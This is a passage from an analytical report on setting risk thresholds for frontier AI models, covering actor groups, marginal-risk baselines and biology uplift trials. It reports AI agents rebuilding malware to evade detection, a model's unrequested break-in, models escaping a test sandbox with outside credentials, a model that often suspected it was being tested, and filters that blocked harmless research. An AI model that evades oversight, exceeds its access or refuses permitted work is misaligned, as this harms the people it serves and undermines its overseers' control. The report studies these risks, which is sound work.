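Sandbrink expected language models and design tools to converge, as the language models made the tools easier to use and eventually became better designers themselves. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show signs of this. In one, the model had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Using its general knowledge and reasoning, it did better than a basic application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. In another, it matched some of the strongest people in the US job market at predicting and designing RNA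 sequences.

Anthropic calls these abilities necessary but insufficient for designing dangerous agents, and neither task involved a pathogen. But the abilities make it harder for the developer of a general-purpose model to argue that only specialised tools affect the ceiling.

### Well-resourced teams and the Mythos 5 judgement

CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could carry the work through from design to deployment. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

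Both statements can be true. Suppose a state team has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon on its own, 15% with the model, and 50% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chances, which is a large uplift, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist. These figures are invented, but Anthropic reasoned similarly about Mythos 5. It thought the model could probably accelerate expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, without replacing most forms of world-class expertise.

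The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

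Six teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and a microbiologist with a doctorate is far from a novice. The exercise also stopped at a written plan. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered original, and it had poor strategic judgement, sometimes continuing with plans after finding flaws in them. The company also couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it expected the model to perform worse in real research than in tests.

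The judgement fits the wording of CB-2, but the threshold has a gap, because a weapons programme with triple the chance of success is more dangerous even if it still needs a specialist. Anthropic partly addressed this gap by adding safeguards anyway. It released the model underlying Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers (automatic filters) that pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities.

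Anthropic had updated its threshold for novel weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In September, it judged that the newer Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

Filters on a public service give no protection if someone steals the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, though it didn't believe such attackers were prioritising this. But for a state able to steal the weights, a risk estimate has to assume no safeguards, as it does for an open-weight model.

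A practical reason to set a separate threshold is that it may require different safeguards. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes one threshold for models that can guide a college-educated person through making and releasing a basic chemical or biological weapon. It proposes another for models that can raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. The second threshold might require safeguards that can withstand state-backed attempts to bypass a model's refusals or steal its weights.

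AI could help even a state that already employs plenty of qualified scientists. Recruiting the best people to a secret project is difficult and risky, and Karnofsky argues that AI could be easier to use. Sandbrink adds that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. A model that let a smaller team do the same work would reduce that difficulty.

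Some states might also want this help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for looking beyond novices, since no model can supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium or centrifuges. CSIS points out that a state that already has engineers and facilities may be held back by a lack of knowledge that a model can provide.

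### Able attackers who attack more

In cyber, much of the added risk may come from people who could already carry out attacks. Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one of its cases, an espionage operator it links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents automatically modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. In another case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group stole over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

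An earlier campaign followed a similar pattern. The Express Tribune reported that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against around 30 organisations and breached a few. Beijing denied involvement.

Suppose 1,000 criminals can each carry out ten attacks a year, and a model lets them each carry out thirty. That adds 20,000 attacks a year, as many as 2,000 new criminals would add at the old rate. A novice test would miss this increase because the model has not newly enabled any actors.

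The evidence also supports watching novices. Anthropic says a hacktivist and several individual criminals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration now separated high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill did. If that is right, sorting attackers into novices and experts may become less useful in cyber than asking how much one operator can do. But Anthropic studied people it had caught, and had no comparable group working without AI.

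Harm also doesn't rise in strict proportion to the number of attacks. In Karnofsky's example of AI-assisted fraud, early incidents might lead banks to improve their detection before losses became very large. Defenders can also use models to find and patch software flaws, though he warns that enough new attacks at once could overwhelm them.

A framework that sets its harm threshold for a single catastrophe can also miss the combined damage from smaller attacks. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused $10 billion in damage. Ten such attacks in a year would cause $100 billion in damage, though each might fall below the threshold. A company worried about the number of attacks should therefore set a limit on total damage over a period, as well as on damage per attack.

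### When the model does the work itself

In the misuse cases above, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A beginner who types in a goal and leaves the rest to AI agents is a newly enabled actor, and a novice trial with realistic tools could detect the effect. When a model causes harm that nobody asked for, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, there is no newly enabled actor to count.

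The ability to carry out such attacks is growing quickly. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of cyber tasks these models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, according to CSIS.

The amount of harm also depends on how models tend to use the ability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

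If we give the model its own row in the formula, Mythos 5.2 shows a rise in ability (s) and a fall in the tendency to misuse that ability (t). There is still good reason to trigger safeguards based on ability, without waiting for evidence of bad behaviour, though a developer might conclude that it can tolerate a more capable model if the model behaves well. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, apart from its sibling Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

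Those safeguards also have to be different, because vetting users doesn't help when no user has bad intentions, and safeguards that begin at release are too late for an accident during testing. The developer has to isolate the model, monitor it and limit its access while still working on it.

Anthropic already has autonomy categories that don't require a human attacker. One covers models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and Anthropic applies it to Mythos 5. Another covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in important fields, including AI itself, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached this level. Karnofsky explains that if a model could stand in for the few hundred people on a top AI research team, running many copies might be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. The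 danger would come partly from the models those copies built, so counting the attackers the first model enabled would be of little use.

A total-capability threshold can easily be too broad, because almost any improvement in coding or planning could help with something harmful. It works better when it specifies a task and a level of independence, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human guidance. This gives evaluators a much clearer idea of what to prevent than a general intelligence score does.

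### Each actor's distance to harm

CSIS considers all these groups together by picturing each harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. A novice starts with a few rungs, while a state programme may already have the staff, money and laboratories. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and the harm becomes feasible when the ladder reaches the gate. An evaluator needs to judge how far each actor's ladder still falls short with the model's help.

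The table applies this idea to the groups discussed above and shows which part of the formula each would mainly affect.

| Group | What it already has | What a model might add | Main value affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | General education and internet access | Explanations and troubleshooting | s |
| Partly trained scientists | Relevant laboratory skills | A few missing steps | s |
| State programmes | Staff, money and facilities | Scarce expertise and new designs | s and d |
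| Practised cybercriminals | Skills, tools and targets | Speed and automation | t |
| A model acting alone | The access its developer gave it | The planning and execution | s and t, with model runs as N |

The scheme makes it harder to overlook a group, and it explains why the same model can be harmless when a novice uses it but dangerous in a laboratory. It also draws attention to things AI can't supply, such as dangerous materials.

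But distance alone doesn't give the risk. CSIS uses the height of a gate to represent difficulty. The picture doesn't show how many people would die, how many actors stand at each distance or how many want to go further. Practised cybercriminals are already at the gate for many attacks, and a model that lets them attack three times as often doesn't bring them any closer. CSIS covers this by asking evaluators to record changes in speed and scale separately. In effect, the ladder helps to estimate s, but evaluators still need the other values in the formula.

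### When to write a separate threshold

The arguments above suggest the following rule.

Developers should set a separate threshold for a group if a model could add an unacceptable amount of expected harm through that group before the model reaches the novice threshold, and if the harm prevented by safeguards or a delay would outweigh their downsides. If a group benefits early but could add little harm, developers should treat its results only as a reason for further testing.

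The condition about costs follows Karnofsky, who includes the loss from delaying or restricting beneficial uses. Applied to the cases in this section, the rule gives different answers:

- For known pathogens, help to experts will often be a reason for further testing. It needs a threshold if many partly trained people lack only the steps that the model supplies.
- For novel weapons, expert teams and state programmes need their own threshold. It should cover a large increase in their chance of success, even if they still need a specialist, and should trigger protection against theft.
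- For cyberattacks, a total-capability threshold can cover both skilled and unskilled users when the model does most of the work. The developer should also measure how much more an already able attacker can do.
- For models that could cause serious harm without direction, a total-capability threshold should trigger containment during development.

Each additional threshold creates another chance of a false alarm. If a company has four thresholds, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%.

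Thresholds for experts are especially burdensome because legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions as people developing weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity. Those predictions help with vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

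Safeguards against experts can also block harmless work, as the changes in Anthropic's filters show. Anthropic called its stronger safeguards for the earlier Claude Opus 4 "a precautionary decision", but it focused them narrowly on certain weapons-related tasks. Partly because of the risk from expert teams, it added filters to Fable 5 that block most biology research tasks. At launch, Anthropic admitted that the model's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests sometimes triggered them.

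Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, and users were making similar requests, about two in five of Fable 5.1's biology blocks added no protection.

Whether such false alarms are justified depends on how much harm an attack would do. In the earlier calculation, a model that doubled willing experts' chance of success from 30% to 60% added 0.06 expected attacks. Suppose a filter prevents that increase but wrongly blocks 1% of the 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates, or 2,000 people. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, the filter prevents 60 expected deaths, and a company would have to weigh that benefit against the medical research the filter slows down. The filter is easy to justify if an attack would kill ten million people, because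 it then prevents 600,000 expected deaths.

A company can also make false alarms less harmful. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, a less capable model answers it, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a life sciences verification programme. This helps legitimate researchers more than a flat refusal would, provided the vetting can distinguish them from the people the threshold is meant to stop.

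## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

Marginal risk is a difference, so it can't be measured until someone chooses a baseline. The sample biology threshold compares amateurs who have a model with similar people who have no generative AI. If the baseline were instead amateurs using last year's model, the same model might seem to make almost no difference.

Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: human performance on particular tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. Attackers can pick whichever competitor's model helps them most, so a comparison with competitors should usually use the riskiest model already available.

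### One model against four baselines

Suppose a company tests a new model in two ways. The model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about failed laboratory procedures, and 20 of 100 amateurs who use it complete a set of laboratory tasks. The table compares these invented results with four baselines.

| Baseline | Result at baseline | Result with the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists answering the questions | 40 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 20 points |
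| Amateurs with the tools of 2023 | 5 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 15 points |
| Amateurs with the company's previous model | 18 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 2 points |
| Amateurs with the riskiest model available | 20 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 0 points |

The model looks dangerous compared with human specialists or the tools of 2023, but harmless compared with either of the newer models. If the company's limit is five percentage points, as in the sample threshold, the model exceeds the limit when measured against the 2023 baseline but falls well below it when measured against the company's previous model.

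Comparing the model with specialists shows whether it could stand in for an adviser most amateurs could never hire. But those 20 points come from questions, so they can't go into the formula for expected harm.

Comparing a model with the previous one helps a developer decide how much new testing to do. It is a poor basis for a threshold, because the result depends on how often the developer releases models. With a limit of five points per release, for example, a 15-point advance exceeds the limit if it comes in one release but not if it is spread evenly over five.

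The riskiest available model is the right comparison for estimating what a company would prevent by withholding its own. Evaluators have to test that model as an attacker would find it, because a weaker model without safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one with good filters. They also have to consider who can get it. Most criminals can't get a model offered only to vetted laboratories, but a state might steal it, so different groups in the formula may need different baselines.

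Choosing a baseline is easier in some other fields. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The organisation often can't check whether the process or the system gives the right answers, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. It can still compare the system with the process it would replace. A frontier model doesn't replace anything in particular, so its developer has to choose what to compare it with.

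The choice between marginal and total risk also matters less for some dangers than for others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk mainly where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. There was no danger of rogue AI before AI existed, so marginal risk equals total risk when measured against a pre-AI baseline. The two differ against a post-AI baseline, since other companies' models might also escape control.

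### How the idea entered AI policy

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through the debate about open-weight models. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues asked people to judge these models relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a procedure with six steps:

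1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step matters because existing defences may already protect against the new danger. For example, a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They stressed that those studies were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but that this didn't make them wrong.

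Using this procedure, the researchers judged that open models posed a low marginal risk at the time in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They found the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a specific person, run them on an ordinary laptop and easily get round any guardrails.

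The finding on software flaws depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is much less certain now that OpenAI says a model has helped produce working exploits for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel. A low marginal risk in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the marginal risk of a model released in 2026, even if the baseline is the same.

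The same paper allows for hypothetical baselines. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can compare publication with offering the model through a controlled online service. The developer then has to examine how well the service's safeguards work, which it might otherwise skip by assuming that a closed release is safe.

The US government took up the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights by NTIA (2024), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The report recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. Most commenters had agreed that marginal risk was the right approach, and the report quotes references to it by Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among others.

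NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater for models with open weights than for similar closed models. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already released.

Under NTIA's definition, a risk is marginal only if it passes all three comparisons, so the one showing the smallest increase in risk determines the result. The hypothetical model in the table would add 15 points over the tools of 2023, but it would pose no marginal risk if a closed model gave amateurs the same help.

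That made sense for NTIA's question of whether open models needed their own rules. If open and closed models are equally dangerous, regulators have little reason to restrict only the open ones. But both may be too dangerous to release, and NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. A developer that cites a low marginal risk in NTIA's sense has shown only that its model is no worse than the alternatives.

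NTIA also pointed out that researchers mostly test models that are already public, so their work can establish the baseline but can't measure what a future release will add. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the weights are released.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types: a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and concluded that companies do not consistently specify which type they use.

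Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed six companies' policies in June 2025. Microsoft counted currently available open-weight models among the existing tools, and Meta counted other frontier models, so both used post-AI baselines. Amazon's comparison with "existing tools" could be pre-AI or post-AI, depending on whether those tools include rivals' chatbots.

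Anthropic used both baselines. It compared a model with the world of 2023 to decide whether the model had dangerous capabilities, and its policy let it reconsider the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Meta's definition goes further than an ordinary post-AI comparison. Williams and colleagues report that a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two available models could each guide the same group through an attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one in particular, so on a literal reading neither reaches the threshold.

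Researchers have begun to estimate risk against a pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and first estimates each step for attackers who don't use language models, drawing on past frequencies, incident reports, case studies and expert review. It then estimates the risk with language models included. The difference between the two is the marginal risk.

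*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyber scenarios ranging from simple phishing to state espionage. For each scenario, it compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a case in which every attacker uses AI fully, and so estimates the risk that AI as a whole adds. A company can use this estimate to judge how serious the danger has become, but not how much of it comes from the company's own model.

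Responsibility for a shared risk is difficult to divide with either type of baseline. If two companies release identical models, a pre-AI baseline makes each responsible for the full increase in risk, although the two models together may add little more than one would. With a post-AI baseline, only the company that releases first is responsible.

The second company's share of the risk can be misleadingly small even when its model is dangerous. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that treating marginal risk as an official concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Its author first thought that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be three to ten times lower than the total. A reader replied with an example in which the marginal risk is far lower than that.

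In the example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making the system safe enough that it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer can claim to add only 3 percentage points. The three claims add up to 9 of the 89 points, even though the catastrophe could be avoided entirely if all three stopped.

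The gap is wide because each developer is very likely to cause the catastrophe without the others. If each had a 1% chance of building such a system, removing one of them would cut the total risk by almost a third. Marginal risk is therefore most misleading when several companies could each easily cause the same disaster, which is also when they have the most to gain from agreeing to stop.

### How small increases add up

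Alaga and Chen worry that with post-AI baselines each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a type of attack causes 100 expected deaths a year before AI, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from what is already available. If each model adds the full 10%, the first release raises the figure to 110 and the second to 121. After eight releases it is about 214 (100 × 1.1⁸), more than double the original risk, even though every model passed the test.

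*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for stating the permitted increase as an absolute amount, as the sample threshold does. An absolute limit slows the growth in the example, because the percentage rule allows the eighth release to add 19 expected deaths a year, compared with 10 for the first. But as the table shows, limiting the increase from each release does not limit the total.

| Rule for each release | Expected deaths a year after 1 release | After 8 releases | After 24 releases |
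|---|---|---|---|
| Add at most 10% to the current risk | 110 | 214 | 985 |
| Add at most 10 deaths to the current risk | 110 | 180 | 340 |
| Keep the total within 10 deaths of the pre-AI level | 110 | 110 | 110 |

These figures are based on the assumption that every release uses its full allowance, older models stay available and defences don't improve. Risk could actually grow much more slowly. A model that trails the best ones may add almost no risk, and defenders may use new models to reduce the danger. But comparing each model with the previous one won't show a company whether this is happening. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists measuring the risk that builds up across the industry as an unsolved problem.

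European transport regulation has a similar-sounding rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Applied consistently, the rule prevents standards from slipping gradually, because it doesn't allow even a small decline in safety from one system to the next. A new railway system can also replace an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to the models that attackers already have.

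Open-weight releases make the problem worse. Once a model's weights are public, the model stays in every later post-AI baseline, including the baselines used by companies that would never have released such a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It says developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, and calls that approach "a slippery slope".

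The marginal risk of an open-weight model can also rise after release, so a comparison on release day can understate the risk it will eventually add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it adds that later fine-tuning (further training by users) can weaken a model's safety protections, and that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can bypass those protections.

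### When others have moved on

A fixed baseline prevents this drift but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard set in, say, 2023 could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. In the laboratory example, a company that holds back its model for adding 15 points over the 2023 baseline may prevent no attacks, since amateurs can get the same help from a rival's model. The company would still lose customers, and the public would miss out on any good the model could have done.

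This is a good argument about what one company can achieve alone, but a weaker one about what the company should measure. A developer can report that its model adds 15 points over a world without AI and none over what is already available, and explain why it thinks release is justified. If it reports only the second figure, nobody outside the company can see that amateurs are now four times as likely to succeed as they were in 2023.

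The Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment alone would have raised amateurs' success rate from 5% to 9% since 2023. Comparing amateurs in 2023 with amateurs who have the model today would wrongly count those 4 percentage points as part of the model's effect.

The baseline should be today's world with AI removed and all other changes kept. The sample threshold uses this baseline by giving the comparison group ordinary software without specifying a date. But a world without AI becomes harder to reconstruct as AI spreads. Search engines now include AI-written answers, people have learned techniques from chatbots, and recent crime statistics reflect attackers who use AI. That will make control groups for trials harder to choose, and is a reason to record good pre-AI estimates while this is still possible.

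A framework can therefore use each baseline for a separate decision:

- To decide whether a capability is dangerous, compare it with today's world without AI.
- To estimate what withholding a model would prevent, compare it with the riskiest model that each group of attackers can already get.
- To stop small increases from accumulating, set a limit on the total increase over the pre-AI level, and say what will happen as the total approaches it.

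The limit on total risk is the hardest to enforce, because no company controls the others' releases. Alaga and Chen nevertheless recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They also ask companies to say which type of baseline they use and to be more open about the factors that affect risk. A company could do both without waiting for its competitors.

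*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Baselines in law

California's SB 53, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) dates to September 29, 2025, sets part of the baseline by statute. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (California Legislature, 2025).

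Because of the last six words of that phrase, a developer can point to a textbook or a scientific paper that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. For information, California therefore uses a baseline without foundation models, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. One legislative summary of the bill's amendments mentions only a "publicly available source", so anyone relying on it might think that a competitor's public model was enough.

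The baseline can change over time. If a journal publishes a dangerous method next year, a model that repeats it may fall under the exclusion from then on. The clause also leaves some hard cases open, such as when a website, which is not a foundation model, republishes something a foundation model wrote.

The exclusion covers only information that exists elsewhere in a similar form. It probably doesn't cover a model's explanation of why a particular user's experiment failed. It also wouldn't cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which the law lists separately. Hacking manuals are public, but the danger in that case comes from what the model does.

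The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes safety measures from security measures, which include protecting a model's weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the code appears to let a company assess security risks relative to open models, but it is less clear whether the company may do the same for safety risks, for example when deciding how strict its filters need to be. The comparison makes sense for security because protecting weights prevents little harm if a thief could legally download an equally capable model.

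## Measuring what a model adds for novices and for experts

Once a company has named an actor and chosen a baseline, it can test how much a model adds. The most direct way is an uplift trial, which works like a drug trial with access to the model in place of the drug. The few published trials seem to conflict. Novices did several times better with a model on computer-based tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with a model were no more likely to finish the work than those without one.

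### How an uplift trial works

A basic trial has four steps:

1. Recruit people who match the actor in the threshold, such as science students with no laboratory training.
2. Choose safe tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous work.
3. Decide at random who gets the model, and give everyone the same other resources.
4. Compare how well each group does, ideally with graders who don't know who had the model.

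The random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more able or more determined. If chance decides who gets access, the two groups differ only in access and luck, and luck matters less as the trial gets bigger.

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial so far in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the 153 recruits were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All of them could use the internet. Half had AI tools blocked, and the other half had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials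 they needed. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessment so that the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

Choosing tasks is difficult because they can be too easy or too hard to show how much a model helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure with bacteria. It recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because a model can't raise the success rate much if most of the control group succeeds anyway. But if hardly anyone succeeds in either group, as happened in Active Site's trial, the comparison depends on a handful of people.

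One remedy, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend, is to split the procedure into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. The trial then shows where a model helps, and it produces useful data even if few people finish.

The safe task must also resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on several dimensions and relying on a safe task only if its results predict results on similar tasks. For example, they suggest it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results, which could leave up to three quarters unexplained. Nobody can run the real attack to check the prediction.

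Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least three arms: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose amateurs score 10% alone and 30% with a model. A trial with only those two arms would show an uplift of 20 percentage points, whatever the model scores alone. If the model alone scores 50%, an amateur who simply copied its answers would gain 40 points. If it scores only 5%, people are contributing a lot themselves, and more skilled users might get further still.

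Their main measure is performance with the model divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made an incapable person capable. That warning is unreliable in a small trial. If none of five people succeeds in the control group and one of five succeeds with the model, that one success could be due to the person's talent rather than the model.

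### What the published trials found

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with GPT-4. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio later ran the computer-based study in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares how well non-experts write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In every study in the table, the control group had only the internet. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

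| Study | Participants | Work | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs | Written answers about creating a threat | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 students | The same | Accuracy 0.25 points higher, not significant |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding tasks | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63 to 6.87) |
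| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a virology protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | A laboratory procedure with bacteria | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks that model building a virus | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% |

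The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers, who found one of the two largest effects, describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. But that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

AISI's figure is also an odds ratio, so its size in percentage points depends on how well the control group did. If 1% of people with only the internet wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that between 4% and 5% did with a model. If 50% did with only the internet, the same ratio would mean 82% with a model. A company that set its limit at an increase of five percentage points would pass the model in the first case and fail it in the second.

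The Scale AI and SecureBio result also depends on fewer people than the study's total of 57. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one coding task each. Although the ten answered many questions, they are too few to show how much novices differ from one another.

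On a virology test, novices averaged 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts with only the internet averaged 22%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

The same study also tested the models alone, and they often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed, and some of them presumably rejected good answers. Users sometimes improve on the model's result, as on one very hard general test where people with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. For written tasks like these, an evaluator should treat the higher of the two scores as what a novice could achieve, since an attacker can learn to defer to the model.

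Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks. The researchers had given everyone doing those tasks the key scientific paper, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read for the answer rather than search for it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected the result. If the researchers' explanation is right, the measured uplift depends partly on how good the control group's resources are.

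In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts seemed to gain more than three times as much as students, but only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The difference may therefore come from the model version rather than from expertise. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

The Los Alamos pilot is too small to show much about the size of the effect. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least as large as three successes to one would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, and the paper gives conflicting totals for the control group after second attempts.

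In Active Site's trial, four of 77 people with models and five of 76 without them completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier. In the laboratory tasks after the first, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without completed 21 of them.

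The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, their estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give a misleading figure of nearly 3, because the same people tend to do well or badly on all of them.

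### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

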